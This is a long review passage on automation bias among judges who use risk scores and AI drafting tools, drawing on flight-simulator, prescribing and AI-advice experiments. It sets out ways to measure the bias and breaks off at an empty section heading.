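# Automation bias in judges who use decision-support systems

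## What automation bias is and how it can be measured in a judge's work

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a computer system's suggestions instead of checking the evidence themselves. Psychologists first described it in airline cockpits, and researchers have since looked for it in hospitals, armies and public offices. It became a concern in courts once judges began to receive statistical scores about defendants and, more recently, text drafted by software. The judge still makes the final decision, but this is little protection if the judge looks only at the system's output.

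Researchers have not settled whether judges show automation bias. Most of the direct evidence for the bias comes from pilots, students and medical staff. Research on sitting judges often finds that they overrule the system, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of work on AI and judicial decisions, found no sign of over-reliance in that research. Some of the apparent conflict may arise because the two bodies of research measure different things.

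### The systems judges meet

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, recommendation, summary or draft to a person who makes the final decision. The kind researchers have studied most in courts is the risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. American judges see these scores when deciding on pretrial release and sentences, and parole boards use them too. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent pretrial tool, adds up points for nine factors. COMPAS, sold by Equivant, has little public documentation, but outsiders who tried to reconstruct it arrived at a similar additive formula. The LSI-R, an older tool for sentencing and probation, came out of clinical psychology in the 1990s. Although these tools are labelled "AI", Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one in use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's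 parole board.

These scores are moderately accurate. A common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfectly separating people who go on to offend or miss court from those who do not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values between 0.64 and 0.73. Judges who use the scores will therefore regularly see misleading ones.

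Courts also use, or are considering, software that retrieves case law, summarises files and assembles documents. A legal research assistant built on generative AI answers a question in prose and lists authorities, and the same technology can draft a ruling. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) studies imagined scenarios for generative AI in legal disputes. In some of them, software gives judges case overviews and live references to other cases, but people still make the decision.

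Some of these systems take much more effort to check than others. A judge could compare the inputs to a nine-factor score with the defendant's record fairly quickly. To check a summary of a long file, the judge has to read the file, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers call the amount of information and reasoning that a check requires *verification complexity*.

### Commission errors and omission errors

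In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Kazim and Tomlinson report in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) that this definition is still widely used. Mosier and Skitka distinguished two kinds of error that result from the bias.

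A commission error occurs when a person acts on a system's wrong suggestion. For example, a pretrial judge might receive a score that puts a defendant in the highest risk group. The score counts a conviction that belongs to another man with the same name, and the defence has filed the court record that proves the mistake. The judge makes a commission error by ordering detention based on the score.

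An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose a judge uses a summary tool that marks inconsistencies in the evidence. A witness gave two different times for the same event, but the tool does not mark the conflict. The judge does not notice it either, although both statements are in the file, and relies on the witness in the ruling.

Software that alerts people tends to produce omission errors, and software that recommends an action tends to produce commission errors. A draft ruling can produce both, because it proposes an outcome and may leave out a party's argument. Kazim and Tomlinson, who write about government officials, add that accurate output can also lead to worse decisions. An official may focus on one correct score and neglect the rest of the file, or may use the score for a decision it was never meant to inform. A judge would make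 the second mistake by using a score that predicts missed court dates to help choose a prison term.

In both courtroom examples, the judge had access to the contradicting evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats this access as part of the concept. If the record of the mistaken identity had never reached the court, the detention would still be a mistake, but it would not be automation bias. The paper distinguishes a weak form, in which the person never consults the available evidence, as when the judge leaves the defence filing unopened, from a strong form, in which the person sees the evidence and follows the system anyway. A judge who reads the filing and sides with the score shows the strong form, in effect giving the software more authority than the court record.

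Jovchevski and colleagues would also exclude errors that an unreasonable workload forces on people. That exclusion is awkward for courts, because heavy caseloads are one of the main reasons to expect automation bias there. It makes sense for deciding whom to blame but less sense for finding out how many wrong decisions an arrangement produces, and the measure set out below counts such errors.

### Complacency, justified reliance and distrust

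Complacency is the concept closest to automation bias. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, found no agreed definition of complacency, but most definitions combine contentment with a failure to examine the raw data carefully. Complacency thus describes how a person monitors a system, while automation bias appears in the person's decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, regard the two as overlapping, with attention central to both.

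Alberdi and colleagues further object that the word implies the operator is at fault. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and found automation bias effects that could coexist with the readers' stated mistrust of the tool. One mechanism they propose is that readers come to demand stronger signs of cancer before acting on a spot the software has left unmarked. Another is that false alarms take up time readers need for the rest of the image. A judge who dislikes a risk score may be open to the same effects.

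Relying on a system can also be sensible. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people who decide with AI advice. On the usual definition, people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think this definition is too crude because it judges each choice by its outcome. A person can follow a good policy and still be wrong in a particular case. They instead compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and define over-reliance as siding with the system more often than that decision-maker would. If a score has been more accurate than the judge's own predictions, and nothing in the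 file gives reason to doubt it, following it is reasonable even in the cases where it proves wrong.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people discount a system's advice even when it is better than their own judgment, often after they have seen the system fail. It may be more common than automation bias in some settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 1,592 members of the American public. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The experiment covered only commission errors and did not study judges. One person can also show both tendencies, trusting a score that confirms their beliefs about a defendant and dismissing one that does not. Researchers call this *selective adherence*.

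### Why agreement does not show bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a randomised trial in which judges followed the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time. Such a figure is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because the judges may have deferred to the score or reached the same view by reading the criminal record it summarises.

Guo and colleagues build this difficulty into their definition of reliance:

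*reliance = Pr(final decision = system's recommendation | system's recommendation ≠ person's own judgment)*

Reliance is the probability that a person ends up siding with the system, given that the two initially disagreed. It is undefined for cases where they agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also excludes those cases and sorts the rest by whether the person or the system was right. Under this scheme, a person over-relies when they start with the correct answer and abandon it for incorrect advice.

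High agreement therefore does not establish bias, and a judge who often overrides the system (departs from its recommendation) may still be biased. For example, two judges might use a system that gives yes-or-no recommendations and is right in 85 of 100 cases. Both follow it in 70 cases and override it in 30, so their agreement rates are identical. The first judge overrides all 15 of the system's wrong recommendations and 15 of its correct ones. This judge makes no commission errors and decides 15 cases wrongly. The second judge overrides only correct recommendations and follows all 15 wrong ones, and so decides 45 cases wrongly.

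To find the disagreements, a researcher has to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. Most laboratory studies ask for an initial decision, show the advice, then ask again; 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a step-by-step procedure like this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used one with medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Across 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%, and from wrong to right 29 times. The 560 include cases where the AI's advice was correct, so the 7% doesn't measure how often wrong advice did damage. Percentages from different studies often can't be compared for reasons like this.

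The procedure has a drawback for studying courts, because people who must give their own judgment first have already looked at the evidence, and failing to look is a large part of automation bias. A judge who sees the score before reading the file may be more prone to the bias.

### A measure and a worked example

A more direct test compares people who receive wrong advice with people who decide the same cases without any:

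*automation bias = error rate with wrong advice − error rate with no advice*

The subtraction removes the mistakes people would make even without the system. For omission errors, the system's failure to flag a real problem counts as wrong advice.

An invented example shows what the measure captures. Suppose that judges who work without a system decide 20% of cases wrongly. With correct advice their error rate falls to 10%, and with wrong advice it rises to 45%. Automation bias is then 45 − 20 = 25 percentage points. Suppose further that the system is right 85% of the time. The overall error rate with the system is

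0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 45% = 8.5% + 6.75% = 15.25%,

which is lower than the 20% the judges managed alone. In 2,000 cases the numbers come out as follows, assuming that unaided judges err equally often whether the system is right or wrong.

| System's advice | Cases | Errors without the system | Errors with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,700 | 340 | 170 |
| Wrong | 300 | 60 | 135 |
| All | 2,000 | 400 | 305 |

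Substantial automation bias can thus occur alongside a better overall record. Skitka described a similar result in *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates monitored simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it, a gap of about 38 percentage points. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, averaging 88.67 compared with 83.68.

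With the error rates in the invented example, the system prevents more wrong decisions than it causes only if it is right in more than about 71% of cases. The gains and losses also fall on different people. Correct advice prevents 170 wrong decisions, while wrong advice causes 75 in cases that judges would have decided correctly without it.

A low score on this measure also does not mean that judges are using the system well. Of the 305 remaining errors, 170 come from judges who went against correct advice. Judges who followed the system blindly would make 300 errors, five fewer, but would show an automation bias of 80 points. On the table's assumption, a judge's unaided view would conflict with the system's advice in 580 of the 2,000 cases, and the system would be right in 340 of those, or 59%. A judge who could not tell when the system was right would therefore make the fewest errors by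 always following it.

That could count as appropriate reliance by Guo and colleagues' standard. Jovchevski and colleagues would still object, because they hold that such deference compromises a duty to exercise human judgment when the stakes are high, regardless of its effect on accuracy. The objection is especially strong for judges, whose job is largely to exercise that judgment. The measure can't settle this dispute, because it shows how much damage wrong advice does but not whether a court should use the system.

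The baseline must be unaided judges' error rate on the same cases that the aided judges decided, because systems may fail on unusual cases that people also find hard. If unaided judges got 35% of the system's 300 failures wrong, instead of 20%, the bias in the example would shrink from 25 points to 10.

### Obstacles to using the measure in court

The test requires someone to know which advice was wrong. For a risk score, someone must first define "wrong". If a score gives a defendant a 30% chance of rearrest, neither a rearrest nor the absence of one proves it wrong. The score can be judged right or wrong only after someone chooses a cut-off above which a person counts as high risk, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this choice is normative.

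Missing outcomes also make automation bias hard to measure, a difficulty researchers call the selective labels problem. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends or misses a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done, which hides one of the errors that matters most here, when a judge follows a score that wrongly recommends detention. Field data will therefore tend to reveal commission errors only when a judge follows a wrong recommendation to release, which a later arrest can expose.

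Researchers can try to fill the gap by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded characteristics. That assumption fails if judges detain people for reasons the data do not record, such as a gang tattoo or a lack of remorse. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in a 2018 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, used the random assignment of cases to judges of differing leniency. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, and those defendants' behaviour helps to fill in the missing outcomes. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers had to run simulations under several assumptions. Court records of outcomes are also flawed, since many crimes never lead to an arrest. Records of missed court dates are more dependable.

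Judges also have aims that a risk score does not account for. A sentence usually reflects retribution and deterrence as well as the chance of reoffending, so a judge who imprisons a low-risk offender for a grave crime has not necessarily misjudged the risk. A researcher who scored that decision against later arrests would count it as an error, though it may not be one. This is less of a problem where the law limits what judges may consider, as it did for the judges in Kleinberg's data, who could consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

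Errors are harder to identify in rulings on points of law. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a study of the European Union's AI law, which names the bias, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that no outside standard can establish that a judicial decision is correct, so it can be assessed only through another legal procedure. An appeal court can reverse a ruling, but its own ruling rests on the same kind of authority. They add that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, because showing a psychological bias usually takes many data points. In a lawsuit, they expect the evidence to come from experts who review the conditions of the decision, for instance time stamps that show how long a person spent on it.

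Their argument is strongest for contested questions and weaker where the law gives a fairly clear answer. Some experiments measure judges' decisions against precedent. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model a case that human judges had already decided under nearly identical experimental conditions, and found that the model applied precedent more accurately than the judges did. Its follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), drew on a different experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, in which judges again paid little attention to the law. Whether those judges made mistakes depends on whether good judging means following precedent alone, an old dispute in legal philosophy with which *Judge AI* itself ends. Researchers can rely less on precedent as the measure of error by planting a mistake that hardly any lawyer would defend, such as a citation to a nonexistent case, and counting how many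 judges let it through.

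## Flight simulator experiments: how deference to a system arises

Psychologists can plant errors of this kind in flight simulators because the instruments show which action is right. In 1992 Mosier, Palmer and Degani reported a simulation in which an automated monitor indicated that one engine was damaged and the traditional instruments indicated the other. About 75% of crews with an electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's condition shut down the engine the monitor indicated, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists. The figures appear in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade magazine's account of the early research.

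### Students with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared how people with and without an automated aid handled identical events. Skitka had described the experiment, which involved 80 undergraduates, to NASA a year earlier. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the simulated aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in a red zone. The aid announced these events and told its users which button to press. The experimenters warned these users that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

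The published miss rates for the six events that the aid failed to announce were 41% with the aid and 3% without it, as Aviation Today reported. Any button press counted as noticing an event, so a miss meant that the student did not react at all. On another six events the aid gave a direction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it 65% of the time, even though the right answer was on the screen. Only one student resisted all six wrong directions, and 23% followed every one. The unaided group received no directions, so there is no baseline for the 65% commission error rate.

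The students underestimated the aid. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. The more often students thought it gave wrong directions, the fewer errors they made. But as a group they often followed the aid, which they considered fallible, even when a source they knew to be perfect contradicted it.

The aided students' own monitoring added little to their overall score. The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. The aided students averaged 88.67. They responded correctly to between five and six of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but made errors on about five of the 88 on which it was right.

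### Pilots and a false fire alert

Undergraduates with ten minutes' practice have far less experience than professional pilots. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

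Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Some also remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never shown, an effect the researchers called phantom memory. If judges' memories work the same way, a judge's sincere recollection that other evidence supported a risk score would be weak proof that the judge had checked the score.

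The fire alert is a less clean test than the student experiment because no comparison group received the same false alarm from an ordinary fire bell, and a pilot has good reason to act fast on any fire warning. Aviation Today also suggested that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt his own understanding before he doubts the computer. The study does show that professionals who knew the rule for confirming a fire did not apply it.

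### Why people defer

Skitka and her co-authors offered several explanations, and the simplest is that people avoid mental effort. Checking an aid against the gauges takes attention every time and usually confirms the aid's output. People therefore begin to treat the output as the result of a check and stop looking for other information. If this explanation is right, the judge in the earlier example of the defendant and his namesake never opens the defence filing, and would catch the mistake more often if the filing were short or if the screen showed it next to the score.

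The student experiment gives this explanation mixed support. If the aid had spared the students effort, they should have found the session easier or done better with the joystick. But Skitka found that students with and without the aid rated the tasks as equally difficult and reported trying equally hard, and those with the aid tracked the target no more accurately.

Another explanation is that people treat the computer as an authority. They may see the contrary evidence but defer anyway because they believe the computer is more likely to be right than they are. Such a judge would read the defence filing and still follow the score, so displaying the filing more prominently on the screen would make no difference. Judges would also defer more to a tool with greater official standing.

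Skitka tested this by removing the need to search. Seventy students read a scenario based on the 1992 simulation, in which a computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed that the other was failing. They chose between the two 18 times, and each time they learned how often the computer and the gauges were right. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students chose the more reliable source. Two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, also produced averages close to zero. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to look for other evidence, rather than seeing it and discounting it.

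That conclusion may be too strong. A percentage beside each source encourages people to compare the sources directly, but real users seldom have such figures. A judge usually does not learn how often the score is right for similar defendants or how reliable the defence's evidence is. The average of zero also hides differences between students, some of whom consistently leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

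The car and nuclear scenarios revealed a separate tendency to favour whichever source recommended action. Students were especially ready to shut down the reactor when leaving it running might release radioactivity, even if the warning came from the less reliable source. Fear of blame for a released defendant's next crime might by itself lead judges to follow high-risk scores more readily than low-risk ones, and they would then respond the same way to a probation officer's warning. A field study that found this pattern would need to rule out simple caution before attributing it to automation bias.

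People may also share responsibility with the machine. People tend to try less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and Skitka and her co-authors suggested that a computer can act as another member of the group. In the student experiment, those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, as did those who believed it made them more accurate (correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.66). But the students answered these questions after the session, so some may have been explaining their reliance after the fact. If the explanation holds for judges, they will scrutinize a score less when it feels like a colleague's contribution to a joint decision, and more when they feel solely answerable for the result. Adding people would not necessarily help, since two-person crews in a later experiment by Skitka made as many errors as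 people working alone.

### Looking without seeing

All three explanations leave out a possibility that researchers could detect only by recording what people looked at. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, an aid proposed a diagnosis. The readings needed to verify the diagnosis were hidden until the student clicked on them, so the computer log showed which readings each student had checked.

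In the first experiment, 18 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. In a group without an aid, 93% diagnosed the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 had skipped at least one necessary reading, which fits the effort explanation. The other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it kept their normal pace.

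In a second, more direct test with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had not opened all the readings, four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and only one knew that they contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Of the 77 who rejected it, only four had similar trouble recalling the readings.

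Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and attribute it to a withdrawal of attention. The evidence is weak because it comes from only four cases, and it may have another interpretation. Three of the four people remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower. The diagnosis could have filled a gap in their memory, much as the fire alert seems to have done for the pilots.

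Either way, if this explanation applies to judges, a judge could read the defence filing at the usual speed and not register that the conviction belongs to someone else. A log would still show that the judge had consulted the evidence, and the ruling might even cite it. This error fits neither the weak form of automation bias, in which the judge doesn't consult the evidence, nor the strong form, in which the judge knowingly rejects it. Only one student knowingly followed the aid over the evidence, which suggests that the strong form was rare, at least in this task.

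### The attentional model

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey combined much of this into one model. The person, the situation and the system together affect how much attention someone gives to the information behind the system's output. When other tasks compete for attention, people tend to take it from the task the system seems to be handling. In the model, this loss of attention largely explains both omission errors, in which people miss problems the system does not flag, and commission errors, in which they accept its advice without properly processing the evidence against it.

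A reliable system can make this worse over time. Someone who checks a little less carefully saves some effort and suffers no consequences as long as the system is right. This rewards the reduced checking, and the person may then check even less. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop and contrast it with a negative loop, in which a visible failure lowers trust and restores checking. They expected the negative loop to be much stronger.

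Their second experiment tested both. Half of the students saw the aid fail at the start of the session. When it failed at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Trust fell sharply after one failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The students who had seen the early failure kept checking thoroughly even after their trust had returned.

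The evidence for the positive loop was weaker. Trust rose as correct diagnoses accumulated, but checking did not decline significantly over the session. Among students who had seen no early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. The difference is too small to show that a longer run of success made students more careful, but there was no sign that it made them less careful. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, whereas habits at work form over months or years, so the experiment may have been too short.

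The model predicts that a judge will check scores less after a long run of sensible-looking ones, and that checking will decline faster when other work competes for attention. It also predicts that a judge who has caught one bad score will check later ones more carefully. Senior judges would probably be susceptible too, since the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners.

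### What research on current AI adds

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. Eleven of the studies were in health care, and the review does not list courts among the other fields. Its evidence on expertise largely supports the earlier finding. In a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, wrong AI suggestions greatly reduced accuracy even among the most experienced, from 82% to 46%, compared with a fall from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced. However, some other studies found specialists much less affected, and the review concludes that professional experience is the most important protection.

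The idea that people save effort fits the evidence on newer systems fairly well. People preferred AI tools that demanded less thought, even when the tools did not improve their decisions. In a study of hiring, people who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Explanations of the AI's reasoning often failed to help, in some cases because they were complex and tiring to process.

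The evidence is weaker that people defer to a system because they see it as an authority. Radiologists in one study rated advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, yet still relied on it, so they are unlikely to have been deferring to a source they thought superior. Participants in a financial cooperation game, however, followed advice labelled as AI even when it contradicted the information in front of them. The review also found conflicting results on whether people who are generally trusting rely more on AI. Trust in the particular system and situation predicted reliance better.

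The evidence on responsibility is sparse. In the hiring study, emphasising people's responsibility for the outcome did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked the AI's advice. This suggests that a reminder of responsibility is not enough, but people can know they are formally responsible and still feel that the system is sharing the work. On attention, a study of mammograms found that coloured maps marking suspicious areas led radiologists to over-diagnose when the AI was wrong, probably because they concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest. A tool that highlights passages in a case file could draw a judge's attention in the same way.

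Three of the reviewed studies found no automation bias. Their participants tended to follow advice that matched their existing beliefs. In one study, people deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts were more willing to act on a low algorithmic score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. The cockpit experiments were unlikely to reveal this selective adherence because they tested advice about engines, about which few people hold stereotypes. Judges do have prior beliefs about defendants, so attention alone is unlikely to fully explain their behaviour. Other studies in the review suggest a role for anchoring, in which the first figure or opinion a person encounters influences their judgment.

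Romeo and Conti cannot settle which explanation is best, because they treat complacency and automation bias as interchangeable and the studies they reviewed most often measured agreement with wrong AI recommendations. That measure does not show whether people never looked at the evidence, looked at it without taking it in, or took it in but followed the recommendation anyway. Manzey and colleagues separated these three cases by combining click logs with immediate questions, but few researchers have repeated that combination.

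### From the cockpit to the courtroom

In the student experiment, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so students could not correct an error caused by a brief lapse. They also had to steer throughout. A judge can usually return to the file before ruling and need not do another task while reading it. Judges should therefore be less prone to errors from divided attention, though this advantage should shrink on days when they decide many short cases in a row. Extra time helps less if the judge has already looked at the contrary evidence and failed to take it in.

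The student experiments also differed from court because the gauges were always right and the students knew it, so siding with the aid against them was plainly a mistake. Judges have no evidence that reliable, because court records contain errors, witnesses lie and lawyers argue for their clients. A judge who prefers a score to a contested piece of evidence may be weighing the two sensibly, and error rates measured with perfect gauges cannot show how often judges would be wrong to prefer the score.

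Judges are probably in a worse position than pilots to learn from a system's errors. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine is likely to find out, but nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. Judges therefore usually discover an error, which might lead them to check carefully again, only after releasing someone. If the feedback account is right, judges should grow more wary of low-risk scores than of high-risk ones, even when both are wrong equally often.

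In court, a defence lawyer also has every reason to find the system's mistake and point it out, a safeguard the simulators lacked. Argument in open court puts the contrary evidence directly in front of the judge, roughly as Skitka did for participants in the written scenarios where deference to the computer disappeared. This protection depends on the lawyer knowing what the system produced, so it is much weaker when a judge privately consults a research assistant or works from a draft that neither side has seen.

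Writing reasons can force a judge to confront the defence's evidence, provided the judge writes them before settling on an outcome. A judge who writes them afterwards may resemble the pilots, who stated the correct rule in a questionnaire even though they had not followed it. An appeal adds a reader who comes to the case later and examines a specific complaint. This is a more independent check than a co-pilot watching the same screen, but it happens only if someone notices a possible error and appeals, and a detained defendant may have spent weeks in jail by then.

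## Medical prescribing experiments: whether the bias grows with complexity

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in people who had a single task, typically where the system's output was hard to check. This contradicted the prevailing view in research on cockpits and control rooms, which was that the bias arises only when people do several tasks at once. If that view were right, a judge reading a case file would be largely unaffected.

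If automation bias grows with complexity, a judge who works from a summary of a long file is more prone to it than one who works from a short score, even in a courtroom without distractions. The idea is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. When Lyell, Coiera and others varied complexity in their own experiment, it made no difference to the bias.

### The review behind the claim

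Lyell and Coiera searched nine databases for research from 1983 to 2015. They found 890 papers and included 40, six of them about health care. They included a study only if it involved automation that led to errors and its participants could do the task by hand and check whether the automation was right. That last requirement resembles Jovchevski and colleagues' condition that the evidence be available.

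The two researchers grouped the tasks, noted whether participants had other work to do at the same time, and rated each task for verification complexity. *Bias through Verifiability* (Hondrich and Ruschemeier, 2023), a short paper on how the law should treat decision-support systems, describes the underlying definition as a count of the steps in which a person acquires, transforms, interprets or uses information. Checking whether a needle is in a gauge's red zone takes very few steps. Checking a proposed diagnosis in the life-support simulator described earlier takes more, because the student has to open several readings, know what each should be and decide whether the pattern fits the fault.

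By the same count, even one sentence of a case summary can take a lot of work to check. To confirm that the witnesses agree about the time of an event, for example, the judge has to find and compare every statement that mentions the time.

Lyell and Coiera found that among people doing only one task, automation bias occurred mostly in diagnosis, where verification was complex, and less in monitoring. They also thought that complexity adds up across simultaneous tasks, which would explain the older findings. Watching one gauge is too easy to produce the bias, but watching it while steering and following a map may be hard enough, and so may a difficult diagnosis by itself.

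Lyell and Coiera's paper is a systematic review, not a meta-analysis, so it gives no pooled estimate of how much the bias grows as checking becomes harder. They describe the literature as fragmented, with large differences in how studies reported the bias. Few studies statistically compared people using automation with people working without it.

The comparison between studies is also weak because diagnosis differs from monitoring in more than the number of steps. A diagnostic aid usually proposes an answer that a person can accept, while a monitoring aid often fails by not giving an alert. Either this difference or the number of steps could produce the pattern. A review limited to studies in which automation led to errors may also miss complex tasks in which people checked the automation's output successfully. The step count is rough too, since reading a 300-page file could count as one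 step or as 300.

An earlier review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled studies of decision support in medicine and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). If unaided doctors decided 20% of cases wrongly, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%, an automation bias of five percentage points on the measure used here. The review lists task complexity, workload and time pressure among the conditions that may affect the bias, but the 26% figure does not separate simple tasks from complex ones. No later meta-analysis appears to have tested complexity directly, so the claim that the bias grows with complexity depends on individual experiments.

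### 120 medical students and a prescribing system

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, recruited 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed medicines for nine imaginary patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient had a brief history and a list of medicines, one of which was unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

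The system gave no alerts for three patients and correctly warned about the unsafe medicine for another three. It did not warn about the unsafe medicine for the remaining three, and it raised a false alarm about a safe one. A student who prescribed the unsafe medicine made an omission error, and a student who withheld the safe medicine because of the false alarm made a commission error.

The students could look up any medicine in a drug reference built into the system, and each alert gave direct access to the relevant entry. The experimenters told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should believe the reference if it contradicted an alert. Like Skitka's students watching the gauges, they could easily find the right answer.

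The researchers varied task complexity by changing the amount of information. Simple scenarios listed three medicines and contained six pieces of information, counting the medicines. Complex ones listed eight medicines and contained 17 pieces of information, any of which might make a medicine unsafe. In a third version, the researchers interrupted students while they were reading drug information in a simple scenario. The students had to find three facts, remember them and calculate a dose before they could continue.

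The last column of this table shows automation bias as defined earlier, which is the error rate with wrong alerts minus the error rate with no alerts. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by a tenth of a point from the difference between the rates shown.

| Scenario | Type of error | No alerts | Wrong alerts | Automation bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Omission | 45.8% | 79.2% | 33.3 |
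| Simple | Commission | 3.3% | 69.2% | 65.8 |
| Simple, interrupted | Omission | 54.8% | 79.3% | 24.5 |
| Simple, interrupted | Commission | 6.0% | 59.5% | 53.5 |
| Complex | Omission | 48.3% | 75.0% | 26.7 |
| Complex | Commission | 12.5% | 64.2% | 51.7 |

Wrong alerts greatly increased errors in every version. Over all the scenarios, omission errors rose from 49% without alerts to 78% with wrong ones, and commission errors rose from 7% to 64%. Correct alerts cut omission errors to 8%. The risk ratios for wrong alerts are about 1.6 for omission errors and 8.7 for commission errors, both well above the pooled ratio of 1.26. The commission ratio is so high partly because students rarely withheld a safe medicine unless an alert prompted them to.

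In 8% of the scenarios with correct alerts, the students overrode the warning and prescribed the unsafe medicine, sometimes reasoning that the patient usually took that dose. They had trouble recognising both when the system was right and when it was wrong.

Some of the 29-point rise in omission errors may be due to false alarms. Whenever the system failed to warn about an unsafe medicine, it also raised a false alarm about another medicine for the same patient. A student who had just dealt with that alarm might have assumed that the system had found the problem. An experiment with missed warnings alone could therefore find a smaller effect.

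Complexity did not increase the bias. When the alerts were wrong, students made slightly fewer errors of both kinds in complex scenarios than in simple ones, though neither difference was statistically significant. The gaps in the last column, which measure automation bias, also shrank with complexity, from 33 to 27 points for omission errors and from 66 to 52 for commission errors. Lyell and colleagues compared the error rates under wrong alerts but reported no test of whether the gaps differed, so the fall could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the fall for commission errors came from a higher baseline, because students working without alerts withheld safe medicines more often when the list was long.

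Interruptions had no significant effect either. The researchers point out that half-finished orders stayed on the screen and that students had plenty of time to resume them. A judge interrupted while working through paper files may have fewer reminders of where they stopped.

The experiment's result on complexity is not decisive. Lyell and colleagues suspect that their two levels of complexity were too similar, since unaided students missed almost half of the unsafe medicines at both levels. They chose the sample size to detect a difference of at least 25 points between wrong alerts and no alerts, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect of complexity. Omission errors were also already near 80% in the simple scenarios, which left limited room for the rate to rise.

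In another study they cite, Goddard and colleagues (2014) asked general practitioners what they would prescribe in a set of clinical scenarios. The suspicion about similar levels does not apply here, because the doctors' accuracy without advice differed significantly between medium and difficult scenarios. Difficulty still had no effect on commission errors.

### Mental effort and checking

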